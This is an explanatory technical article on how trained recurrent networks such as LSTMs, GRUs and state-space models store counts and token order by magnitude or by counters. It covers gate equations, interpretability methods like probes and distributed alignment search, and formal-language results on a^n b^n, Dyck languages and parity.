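# Magnitude-based and counter-like encodings in trained recurrent networks

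## Recurrent networks and three ways to store a variable

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores everything it keeps from earlier items in a single fixed-length vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state. The items are usually tokens, which are symbols or words from a fixed vocabulary. A trained network can give each fact its own direction in the space of possible vectors, which is what most researchers look for when they study a network's internals. It can also encode information in the size of the numbers. Two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, do this in some tasks. LSTMs count by increasing a number in the state, and small GRUs store the order of a list by writing each token at a smaller scale than the one before.

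The fixed length of the state makes storage a problem. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a record of earlier inputs that grows with the text, but a recurrent network has to fit everything it keeps into its state. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) describes the state after the last input as a summary of the whole sequence, from which a second network had to produce a translated phrase. The summary therefore has to preserve the order of the inputs as well as their identity. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of /gum/ and /mug/, which contain the same three speech sounds. A state that held only the set of sounds would be identical for both words. The advantage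 of recurrence is that processing time grows only linearly with the length of the sequence, while memory per step stays constant. This is why recurrent designs have come back into wide use as state-space models.

### The recurrent update and its gates

Let x_t be the vector that represents the input at step t, and h_t the hidden state after that step. Every recurrent network applies one function over and over, starting from a state that is usually all zeros:

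```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),   h_0 = 0
```

The simplest version, the Elman network, uses the function h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b). W and U are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and tanh squashes every number to between −1 and 1. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out that each step replaces the old content with a newly computed value. This is a weakness because anything worth keeping must pass through U and the tanh again at every step. The training signal travels back along the same path and tends to vanish over many steps.

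Gates address this problem. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies by another quantity to control how much of it passes through. The logistic sigmoid, written σ, maps any number into this range. Each coordinate of the state has its own gates, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced, has two gates:

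```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)               update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)               reset gate
u_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b_h)    candidate
h_t = (1 - z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ u_t              new hidden state
```

The candidate is the new content that can be added to the state. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When r_t is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input, as if the sequence had just begun. The update gate then blends the old state with the candidate. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. Suppose one coordinate holds 0.8, its candidate is −0.5 and its update gate is 0.1. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, so most of the old content stays.

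Papers differ on the last of the four lines. Chung and colleagues write it as above, as do Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The original GRU paper instead multiplies the old state by z_t and the candidate by 1 − z_t. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) use the original version in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, as does *GRU*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch. In that version, the same gate value of 0.1 turns 0.8 into −0.37. Both versions can express the same networks, because flipping the sign of the gate's weights turns z_t into 1 − z_t, but "closing" a gate has opposite effects in the two. With the equations given here, an update gate near 0 keeps the old state and one near 1 overwrites it.

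The older design is long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden state h and a cell state c:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)    candidate
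c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t            new cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      new hidden state
```

The forget gate is slightly misnamed, since a value of 1 means that the cell forgets nothing. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes to the hidden state, which the rest of the network can read. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the first LSTMs had no forget gate, and that later researchers added it so that a network could reset its own state. Many versions also have "peephole" connections, extra weights through which the gates read the cell directly, but the equations above omit them.

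The difference between GRUs and LSTMs that matters most for storage by size is whether the network can set how much old content to keep independently of how much new content to write. In a GRU, a single gate sets both, and the two shares always add up to 1. An LSTM has a separate gate for each, so both can be near 1 at the same step. LSTMs count this way, by adding new content to nearly all of the old.

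### Direction, subspace and magnitude

A state with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow. The magnitude of the state (3, 4) is the arrow's length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the state by its magnitude gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the state to (6, 8) doubles the magnitude to 10 and leaves the direction unchanged. The state (4, 3) also has a magnitude of 5 but points in a different direction.

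The multiples of (0.6, 0.8), including negative ones, form a straight line through the origin. That line is a one-dimensional linear subspace. A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In two dimensions, the only subspaces are the origin, the lines through it and the whole plane, but a state of 64 numbers has subspaces of every dimension up to 64.

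The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction. It is computed by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (6, 8) gives 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, and (4, 3) gives 4.8. A linear readout is a dot product, possibly with a constant added. The word "magnitude" is ambiguous. It can mean the amount along one chosen direction, which a linear readout returns, or the length of the whole vector, which it does not.

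### Three codes for two tokens

Suppose a network reads two tokens, each either a or b, and has to store them in order. Let (1, 0) stand for a and (0, 1) for b.

One solution gives each position its own subspace. The state has four coordinates, with the first token's vector in the first two and the second token's in the last two, so ab becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). Either token is easy to look up or replace without changing the other, but each additional position requires two more coordinates.

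A counter needs only one coordinate, whose value rises by a fixed step for one symbol and falls by a fixed step for another. If a adds 1 and b subtracts 1, then aa ends at 2 and bb at −2, but ab and ba both end at 0. The counter stores the balance of a's and b's but not their order. Changing the step sizes would not help, because a sum is the same in either order. A counter is therefore not enough when order matters, but some tasks require only the balance, and for those a network can use one coordinate even on long sequences.

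Changing the size of the step with position preserves the order of the tokens. The third code stores both tokens in the same two coordinates, the first at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.4, the ratio Csordás and colleagues use in a toy model. The sequence ab is then (1, 0.4) and ba is (0.4, 1). The larger coordinate identifies the first token. Subtracting that token's vector from ab leaves (0, 0.4), which identifies the second. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of state an onion representation, because each layer has to be removed before the next can be read. Momeni and colleagues describe direction as encoding a token's identity and magnitude as encoding its position.

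| Tokens | Separate subspaces | Counter | Same directions, scales 1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (1.4, 0) |
| ab | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0.4) |
| ba | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | (0.4, 1) |
| bb | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −2 | (0, 1.4) |

The counter is linear in the ordinary sense, because its value is stored along one fixed direction and a dot product with that direction recovers it. The scale code is not obviously linear, because both tokens are stored along the same directions.

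The two coordinates in the table's last column add up to 1.4, so the four states lie on a straight line. From top to bottom, the first coordinate is 1.4, 1, 0.4, 0, while the second token is a, b, a, b. No single threshold on the first coordinate separates the a's from the b's, so a linear readout cannot recover the second token. It can recover the first token with a threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 1. How well the label "non-linear" fits is debatable, since the state is still a weighted sum of token vectors.

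### Languages that need a count and languages that need an order

Researchers often test recurrent networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a precise rule, because the rule determines exactly what a network has to store. The language a^n b^n contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it includes ab and aaabbb but not aab or abab. While reading a string, a network has to track how many a's have not yet been matched by a b. It also has to remember whether the b's have begun, because otherwise it would accept abab. Weiss and colleagues describe a minimal machine for the task, with one counter and three internal states: one for the a's, one for the b's, and one for strings that have already broken the rule.

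Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets, and the number in the name gives the number of bracket types, so Dyck-1 has one. The string (()()) is correct, but )( is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can recognize Dyck-1 with a single count, the number of brackets currently open (the depth), and must reject any string that takes the depth below zero.

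Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so ([]) is correct and ([)] is wrong. The depth is 2 after both ([ and [(, but the next closing bracket must be ] in the first case and ) in the second. The network therefore has to store the open brackets in order, as a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed. With two types, the number of possible stacks doubles at every level and reaches 1,024 at depth ten, while the depth has only risen from 0 to 10. As strings get longer, a fixed set of counters has too few distinct settings to represent every stack. Weiss and colleagues cite a similar result for palindromes with a marked middle, such as abxba, which counter machines cannot recognise if they have to process the input in real time.

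### Probes, swaps and distributed alignment search

Researchers have two main ways to find out what information a trained network's hidden state holds. The first is a probe, a separate classifier that they train to predict some variable from the state while the network stays frozen. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the state's coordinates, while a probe with hidden layers can also detect nonlinear encodings. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the state. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that this does not establish that the network uses the information to produce its output.

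A failed probe also needs careful interpretation, because it may have targeted the wrong variable. The survey describes a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code. Linear probes on the same network reached 99% when trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's.

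To test whether a network uses a stored variable, researchers can perform an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy part of the state from the source run into the same place in the base run, and let the base run continue. They then compare the output with the one they would expect if the copied part held the variable. For example, in the code with separate subspaces, suppose the base is ab, with state (1, 0, 0, 1), and the source is ba, with state (0, 1, 1, 0). Copying the last two coordinates from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the state for aa. If the network now outputs aa, a sequence that neither run contained, then those two coordinates hold the second token and the network relies on them.

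In practice, networks rarely store a variable neatly in a single coordinate. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found two units in a 20-unit LSTM whose activity closely followed a count. But when they copied both units from one run to another, the output was as expected in only about 40% of cases.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a better set of axes before it swaps anything. It learns a rotation R of the state, exchanges a few coordinates in the rotated space, and rotates back:

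```
h_new = Rᵀ [ (I - Π) R h_base + Π R h_source ]
```

Here Π keeps the coordinates chosen for the swap and sets the others to zero, I − Π does the reverse, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The researcher hypothesizes which variable the network stores and works out what the output should be after a swap for many pairs of base and source. Training adjusts R but leaves the network unchanged, bringing the outputs as close to these targets as possible. Grant and colleagues, like earlier researchers, use the term interchange intervention accuracy for the share of new pairs on which the output is right.

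A small example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose the first token is p and the second is q, with a coded as +1 and b as −1, and the network stores the pair turned by 45 degrees, as (p − q, p + q) divided by √2. Then ab is about (1.41, 0) and ba is about (−1.41, 0). Copying the first coordinate from ba into ab changes both tokens, and copying the second changes nothing. Rotating the states back by 45 degrees gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Copying the second coordinate now changes only the second token, giving (1, 1), which is aa. DAS has to find that angle from the output errors alone, and in a state with hundreds of coordinates it searches over rotations of the whole space.

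### The weak and strong linear representation hypothesis

DAS and linear probes both assume that a variable lies along a direction or in a subspace, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Early support came from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. In some of them, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis generally, saying that a layer of a network represents features, or properties of the input, as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

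Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two claims that the phrase conflates: the weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form, that they represent all features this way. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because even a long list of linear features is little evidence about the features nobody has found yet. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender of the weak form can always reply that the claim did not cover that feature.

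Some counterexamples concern only the number of dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need more than one direction. The survey cites their finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs a plane rather than a line, but a plane is still a subspace that a researcher can swap between runs. Csordás and colleagues offer the scale-based storage of small GRUs as a counterexample to the strong form itself. They argue that a token keeps the same direction at every position, so no position has its own subspace.

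## How an LSTM unit counts and why a GRU's count is bounded

An LSTM can count with a single coordinate of its cell state, and Weiss and colleagues give the gate settings that turn such a coordinate into a counter. In the cell update c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, four settings provide every operation a counter needs:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
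| Count up | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

For a^n b^n, the counter goes up at every a and down at every b. A weight of +10 from a to the candidate and −10 from b brings the candidate close to 1 and −1, and a bias of 10 keeps both gates close to 1. On aaabbb the cell value then runs as follows:

```
symbol         a     a     a      b     b     b
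c         0    1     2     3      2     1     0
tanh(c)   0    0.76  0.96  0.995  0.96  0.76  0
```

The last line is the hidden state when the output gate is 1. The rest of the network, including the gates at the next step, receives only this squashed copy of the count. That is enough to distinguish zero from any other count, because tanh(1) is already 0.76. Larger counts give nearly equal values. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 from a count of 10 upward, so counts of 10 and 1,000 produce the same hidden state and differ only in the cell state. A standard LSTM therefore cannot reliably compare two large counters. Peephole connections remove this difficulty because they bypass the tanh.

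All the gate values in the table lie at the ends of the sigmoid's range, where its curve is almost flat. A gate in this region is saturated, so its output barely depends on its exact input: σ(10) is 0.99995 and σ(11) is 0.99998. Training only has to push the input far enough in the right direction, and later changes to the weights have little effect on the gate. A solution that needs a gate at exactly 0.5 is much more sensitive to such changes, since raising the input from 0 to 0.1 moves the gate to 0.525. Weiss and colleagues argue that saturation makes the LSTM's counter relatively easy to reach and maintain.

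### Counter machines

The LSTM's counting coordinates resemble the counters of a simplified k-counter machine, which is a finite-state machine with k whole-number counters added. All the counters start at zero. Each input symbol alone determines whether each counter goes up by 1, goes down by 1, resets to zero or stays the same. The machine's next state depends on its current state, the symbol and which counters are at zero, but not on the size of the nonzero counters. The machine accepts a string if its final state and the final pattern of zeros appear together on a fixed list.

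One counter is enough for a^n b^n, and two are enough for a^n b^n c^n. In the two-counter case, the first counter goes up at each a and down at each b, and the second goes up at each b and down at each c. On aabbcc, the pair runs through (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The internal states detect symbols in the wrong order. In the same way, m − 1 counters are enough for m equal-length blocks of different symbols.

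Such machines cannot recognize palindromes with a marked middle because they have too few configurations. After n symbols, each counter lies between −n and n, so a machine with q internal states and k counters has at most q(2n + 1)^k configurations. With four internal states and two counters, that is 2,500 configurations after 12 symbols, but there are 4,096 strings of twelve a's and b's, so at least two different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration. If each is then followed by the middle marker x and the reverse of the first string, the machine must accept both or reject both, although only one is a palindrome. Adding states or counters only increases the length at which this must happen, because 2^n eventually exceeds q(2n + 1)^k for any fixed q and k.

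LSTMs are slightly more flexible than this simplified machine. Weiss and colleagues observe that an LSTM can learn a^n b a^n, which requires it to count up on each a before the b and down on each a after it.

### Why a GRU runs out of room

A GRU cannot count this way, because its update gate z makes the new state, (1 − z)h + zu, a weighted average of the old state h and the candidate u. The state starts at 0 and the candidate comes out of a tanh, so the state always stays between −1 and 1. If each a raised the state by 0.01, the unit could count at most 100 of them.

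Even those steps are hard to produce. To raise h by a step s, the candidate has to equal h + s/z. With an update gate of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, it must be 0.4 when the state is 0.3, and 0.6 when the state is 0.5. Once the state reaches 0.9, the candidate would have to equal 1, which tanh never does. Saturating the gates does not help. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, shows that a fully saturated GRU unit can only keep its old value or overwrite it with −1 or 1, so it has just three possible values, including the initial 0. Weiss and colleagues expect a GRU to learn to count up to roughly the largest number in its training data, but not far beyond it. LSTM variants that tie the input and forget gates, with i = 1 − f, also cannot keep an unbounded count in a single coordinate, because their update has the same form as the GRU's.

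The simple tanh network has the same limit. Suppose a unit adds 0.1 to its old value at each a and then applies tanh. The value rises more and more slowly and settles near 0.61, because tanh(0.61 + 0.1) is about 0.61. Further a's then no longer change it. With a smaller step the unit can count further, but its count is still bounded.

Replacing tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the upper bound on a unit's value. One unit can then count the a's and another the b's, and the network compares the two totals. It uses two units because a single ReLU unit that added 1 for each a and subtracted 1 for each b could not go below zero, so it would end at 0 for both ab and abb. However, ReLU recurrent networks are notoriously hard to train.

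Spreading the count over several units as binary digits might seem to offer a way out. Let a positive value stand for 1 and a negative value for 0, so that ten units could reach 1,023. Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple tanh network cannot maintain such a counter with three or more digits if one symbol raises it and another lowers it. The middle of three digits shows why:

- From 1 (001), "up" leads to 010 and "down" to 000, so "up" must push the middle unit higher than "down" does.
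- From 3 (011), "up" leads to 100 and "down" to 010, so "up" must push the middle unit lower than "down" does.

In this network, a given symbol adds the same amount to a unit's input regardless of the state, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The proof does not cover GRUs, whose gates can change the effect of a symbol. But Weiss and colleagues doubt that any recurrent network would learn to carry into digits it never used in training.

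### Counting by repeated shrinking

A GRU can also store a count without adding to its state. If the candidate is 0 and the update gate is 0.5, each a halves the state. The network must first write a value close to 1, because halving 0 does nothing. After n a's, the state is then about 2^−n (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), so the exponent gives the count. More generally, an update gate of 1 − 1/k divides the state by k at each step. Small GRUs use partly open gates of this kind to set the scales at which they store tokens.

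The number format limits how far a GRU can count this way. With p binary digits after the point, the smallest positive value is 2^−p, so a GRU can halve a value of 1 only p times before the next result is too small to represent. Dividing by a factor k closer to 1 uses fewer digits per step and in principle allows p / log₂(k) steps. With 16 digits, that is 116 steps for k = 1.1, compared with 16 for halving. Rounding stops the count somewhat earlier, after about 100 steps, because dividing by 1.1 then changes the value by less than half a unit in the last digit. Neighboring counts also differ by only about 9%, so the readout has to be more precise.

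Floating-point formats store an exponent separately, so they can represent much smaller numbers. The usual 32-bit format goes down to 2^−149, which allows 149 halvings. But the rest of the network has to use the value, usually by adding it to other numbers, and 1 + 2^−24 rounds to 1 in this format. A unit that adds the stored value to a bias of 1 therefore loses the count after 23 halvings. A classic proof that recurrent networks can run any program uses similar arithmetic to store a whole stack in one number. Weiss and colleagues calculate that 32 bits allow only about 15 zeros to be pushed onto such a stack.

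Counting down is also a problem because the gate can't multiply the old state by more than 1, so it can halve a value but not double it. Weiss and colleagues conclude that counting down needs a second counter. One unit shrinks at every a, another shrinks at every b, and the network checks whether they end up equal. This check gets harder as the strings get longer. Three a's and four b's leave 0.125 and 0.0625, but 30 and 31 leave two numbers that differ by less than a billionth. The candidate could in principle double a small value by computing tanh(2h), but the recurrent weight would have to be almost exactly 2, since a weight of 1.99 would lose about a fifth of the value over 50 steps.

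### Drift in an imperfect counter

Trained LSTMs do not saturate their gates completely, so their steps are not quite equal. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. After a^n b^n the cell holds

```
0.99n - 0.98n = 0.01n
```

instead of 0. At n = 10 the residue is 0.1, which a readout can easily treat as zero. One extra b would change it to 0.01n − 0.98. From n = 50 onward, that is closer to zero than the residue for the correct string, so a readout that looks for zero starts to favor one b too many. At n = 98 the wrong string fits perfectly, because 98 × 0.99 and 99 × 0.98 are both 97.02. The LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained made this kind of error on long strings.

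A leaky forget gate does more damage, because it shrinks the whole count at every step. Suppose the steps are exactly 1 but the forget gate f is slightly below 1. After n a's the cell holds S = (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f). The b's then subtract the same amount S, while the earlier content decays to fⁿS, which leaves

```
fⁿS - S = -(1 - fⁿ)² / (1 - f)  ≈  -n²(1 - f)
```

The approximation holds while n(1 − f) is small. In that range the error grows with the square of n, while the error from unequal steps grows only in proportion to n. With a forget gate of 0.9999, the cell ends at −0.99 after a^100 b^100, so the readout would favor ending the string one b early. The leak also keeps the cell value below 1/(1 − f), here 10,000, however many a's the network reads. An LSTM counter is therefore unbounded only if its forget gate is exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to 1 only for inputs above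 about 17.

### Formal results that place LSTMs above GRUs

Theorists remove these imperfections by studying saturated networks. They multiply all the weights by a number N and let N grow without limit, which pushes every gate to 0 or 1. Merrill counts the values a state can take after n symbols. A GRU with k units has at most 3^k states, however long the string. An LSTM cell can gain two new values at each step, one above its previous maximum and one below its previous minimum. It therefore has at most 2n + 1 values, and k cells have at most (2n + 1)^k. With ten units and 1,000 symbols, the limits are 59,049 for the GRU and about 10^33 for the LSTM.

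This difference affects which languages the networks can recognize. Merrill proves that saturated GRUs, like saturated tanh networks, recognize exactly the regular languages, which are those that a finite-state machine can recognize. These do not include a^n b^n. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* accordingly describes GRU language models as in some ways only as powerful as simple Elman networks. Saturated LSTMs recognize at least every language that the simplified counter machines can. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) places LSTMs below more general counter machines, which themselves cannot reverse a string or recognize Dyck-2.

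In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) used these results to rank architectures by two properties. One is memory in bits, which stays constant for saturated GRUs and grows with the logarithm of the string's length for LSTMs. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), networks with an external stack rank higher still, with memory that grows in proportion to length.

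The other property is whether weighted finite automata can compute the state. These are finite-state machines that multiply weights along each path through the machine and add up the results. They can compute everything in a saturated GRU's state, but not everything in an LSTM's. The proof uses a counter that goes up at a and down at b but stops at zero. An LSTM implements it by letting the hidden state control the input gate:

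```
i_t = σ(10N h_{t-1} - 2N [x_t = b] + N)
```

The bracket is 1 if the symbol is b and 0 otherwise. If the count is zero, a b makes the sum −N and the gate closes. If the count is 1 or more, the hidden state is at least 0.76 and the gate stays open. To show that no weighted automaton can do the same, Merrill and colleagues write the results in a table, with a row for each number of a's and a column for each number of b's:

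```
          no b   b   bb
no a       0     0   0
a          1     0   0
aa         2     1   0
```

For a weighted automaton, a fixed number of rows would be enough to produce the others as weighted sums, however large the table. But in this table, no additional row is a weighted sum of the ones before it.

Storing a count and using it are therefore separate abilities. The paper's other example is the QRNN, a relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input tokens, not on the hidden state. A single-layer QRNN can count, but it cannot recognize strings made of a^n b^n followed by anything. That requires detecting when the count returns to zero and storing the result, which an LSTM can do.

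Saturation is an idealization that trained networks do not always match. Merrill found that GRUs and tanh networks with only two units learned to count, even on strings longer than those in training, and failed only when random noise was added to their states. A GRU can therefore count over a useful range despite its bounded state, but the codes it learns are sensitive to small disturbances.

### How the ranking depends on arithmetic

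The ranking also depends on how finite precision is defined. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) spell out the definition they take from Weiss and colleagues, which allows unlimited binary digits before the point but a fixed number after it. This definition favors the LSTM because its counter can grow using the digits before the point, while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1 and has only the fixed number of digits after it.

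Number formats on real hardware have a finite set of values, and *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that every language a recurrent network recognizes with such a format is regular. This applies to both LSTMs and GRUs. In 32-bit floating point, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so an LSTM counter that adds 1 at each step stops increasing at 16,777,216. The same format has more than a billion values between 0 and 1, so a GRU unit has enough distinct states but lacks an update that can move through them reliably. The LSTM's practical advantage is therefore a stable counter that training can find, even though the strict mathematical separation between the two disappears on real hardware.

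Some papers prove that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, while others equate them with finite-state machines. Nowak and colleagues attribute this long-standing contradiction to different assumptions about arithmetic, and each result is correct under its own assumption. Precision can also lie between fixed and unlimited, growing with the length of the input. A count up to n takes about log₂(n) binary digits, or about 20 for a million. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that with precision of this order, a recurrent network whose update contains ReLU layers can simulate any counter machine.

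### Counting in state-space models

State-space models have an even simpler update than an LSTM:

```
h_t = A(x_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + B(x_t)
```

Here A gates the old state and B is the new content. Both depend only on the current input, and no tanh limits the result. Setting A to 1 and B to +1 or −1 produces a counter. Sarrof and colleagues prove that such models can handle Dyck-1, a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n.

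Some of the same models cannot recognize parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The gate A is never negative in Mamba, a state-space model, or in any of the others with input-dependent gates that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed. They prove that no model with this restriction can recognize parity at every length with finite precision. On a long run of 1s, the same update repeats and the output converges to a fixed value, but parity requires it to alternate between "odd" and "even". A gate of −1 would solve the problem by flipping the sign of the state at every 1.

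A network can count without limit and still be unable to tell odd from even. Its state holds the count, but a readout for parity would have to change its answer at every whole number, however large, and ordinary network layers cannot do this. Saturated GRUs can recognize parity, because it is a regular language, but they cannot hold an unlimited count.

Whether these models can recognize parity also depends on the number format. Nowak and colleagues confirm that they cannot do so in floating point with nonnegative gates. Multiplying by a nonnegative number, adding a constant and rounding never reverse the order of two values, and repeating an order-preserving step on a finite set of values always ends at a fixed point. With unsigned integers that wrap around, the same equations can recognize parity with a nonnegative gate. In 8 bits, 255 + 1 gives 0, so a state that adds 128 at every 1 alternates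 between 0 and 128. In either format, these models cannot test whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 3, even with negative gates, because they can only produce cycles whose lengths are powers of two.

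## Counters in networks trained on a^n b^n and bracket languages

An LSTM cell with the right gate settings works as a counter, but training won't necessarily produce those settings. Training only reduces errors on the training strings, and mechanisms other than counting can do that too. The first researchers to look inside networks trained on a^n b^n expected a counter but found an oscillator.

### Contraction and expansion in simple networks

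Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in a^n b^n strings with n up to 11. Each network had two hidden units with values between 0 and 1. A network cannot know when the a's will end, but after the first b, one that has tracked the number of a's can predict every remaining b and the a that begins the next string. After two million training symbols, four networks did this correctly up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. The others had only learned to predict that the current symbol would repeat. After another million symbols, none of the successful networks still worked beyond n = 11.

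Both units oscillated, whereas the value of a unit acting as a counter would have risen or fallen steadily with each a. While the network read a's, the swings of one unit shrank. The first b switched that unit off and started the other, whose swings grew until they crossed the threshold for predicting a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. By adjusting the recurrent weights by hand, they extended the range to n = 85, much further than the network had learned to count in training.

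A technical report from the University of California, San Diego, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language in a Recurrent Neural Network* (1995), explains why the two phases can take the same number of steps. For each input symbol, the network has fixed points, which are states that the symbol leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, every further copy of the symbol multiplies the state's distance from that point by a roughly constant factor. A factor smaller than 1 in size pulls the state in and a larger one pushes it away. If the factor is negative, the state also jumps from one side to the other, which produces the oscillation. The a's should therefore shrink the distance by the same factor by which the b's enlarge it, so that the product of the two factors is 1. The report gives the factors for four networks:

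| Largest n handled | Factor per a | Factor per b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

In the last network, five a's shrink a distance of 1 to about 0.10, and five b's expand it back to 0.90. With 25 of each, the distance returns to only 0.58. Each b multiplies the distance by about 1.5, so this error is equivalent to slightly more than one symbol. The network that reached n = 8 looks more like an ordinary counter, because one unit falls steadily during the a's and the other during the b's. But its steps shrink as it approaches its fixed points, and after nine a's it predicted the end of the string one b too early.

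Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman followed this up in 1999 with a simple recurrent network that learned to count up and down. Tiňo, Horne and Giles (2001) cite that work as evidence that saddle points, which attract the state along one direction and repel it along another, can imitate a stack. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* used the same approach to produce networks that also copied and stored their counts. The networks in the table store the count as the size of a deviation that shrinks by a constant factor, much like the repeated halving that a GRU could use, rather than in a counter with a fixed step. Unlike a GRU's update gate, their recurrent weights can also enlarge the deviation.

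### LSTM counters and their range

LSTMs did much better on the same kind of task. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that LSTMs outperformed even networks with specialized or hardwired designs on languages such as a^n b^n. To their knowledge, LSTMs were also the first recurrent networks to learn a^n b^n c^n.

In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained LSTMs with two memory cells and peephole connections on a^n b^n c^n. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on strings with n up to 10 worked up to n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. Training on strings up to n = 40 was enough for correct predictions up to n = 500, the largest value tested.

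They then trained the same kind of network with a Kalman filter, a method that bases each weight change on all the data so far instead of only the latest error. After training on about 2,000 strings with n up to 10, the networks worked up to n = 434 on average, and with a different setting one network worked up to n = 10,000. The architecture was the same, so the short range under gradient descent came from the training method. However, each Kalman filter update requires much more computation, and some runs never learned the training set.

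The trained networks generally used the standard two counters, one comparing a's with b's and the other b's with c's, and the gates cleared the first counter at c. Gers and colleagues add that such a counter can take slightly smaller steps up than down, so that it drops below zero at the last matching symbol. With steps of 1 up and 1.001 down, for example, the value first becomes negative at the nth b for every n up to 1,000. This small difference can make the end of the string easier to detect, but it also limits how long a string the counter can handle.

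Weiss and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with 10 dimensions to accept or reject whole strings, with n up to 100 for a^n b^n and up to 50 for a^n b^n c^n. On a^n b^n, the LSTM was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected the correct string and accepted the one with an extra b, as a drifting counter would. The GRU accepted an extra b from n = 39 and two extra b's from n = 98, both within its training range. It stopped accepting correct strings after n = 198.

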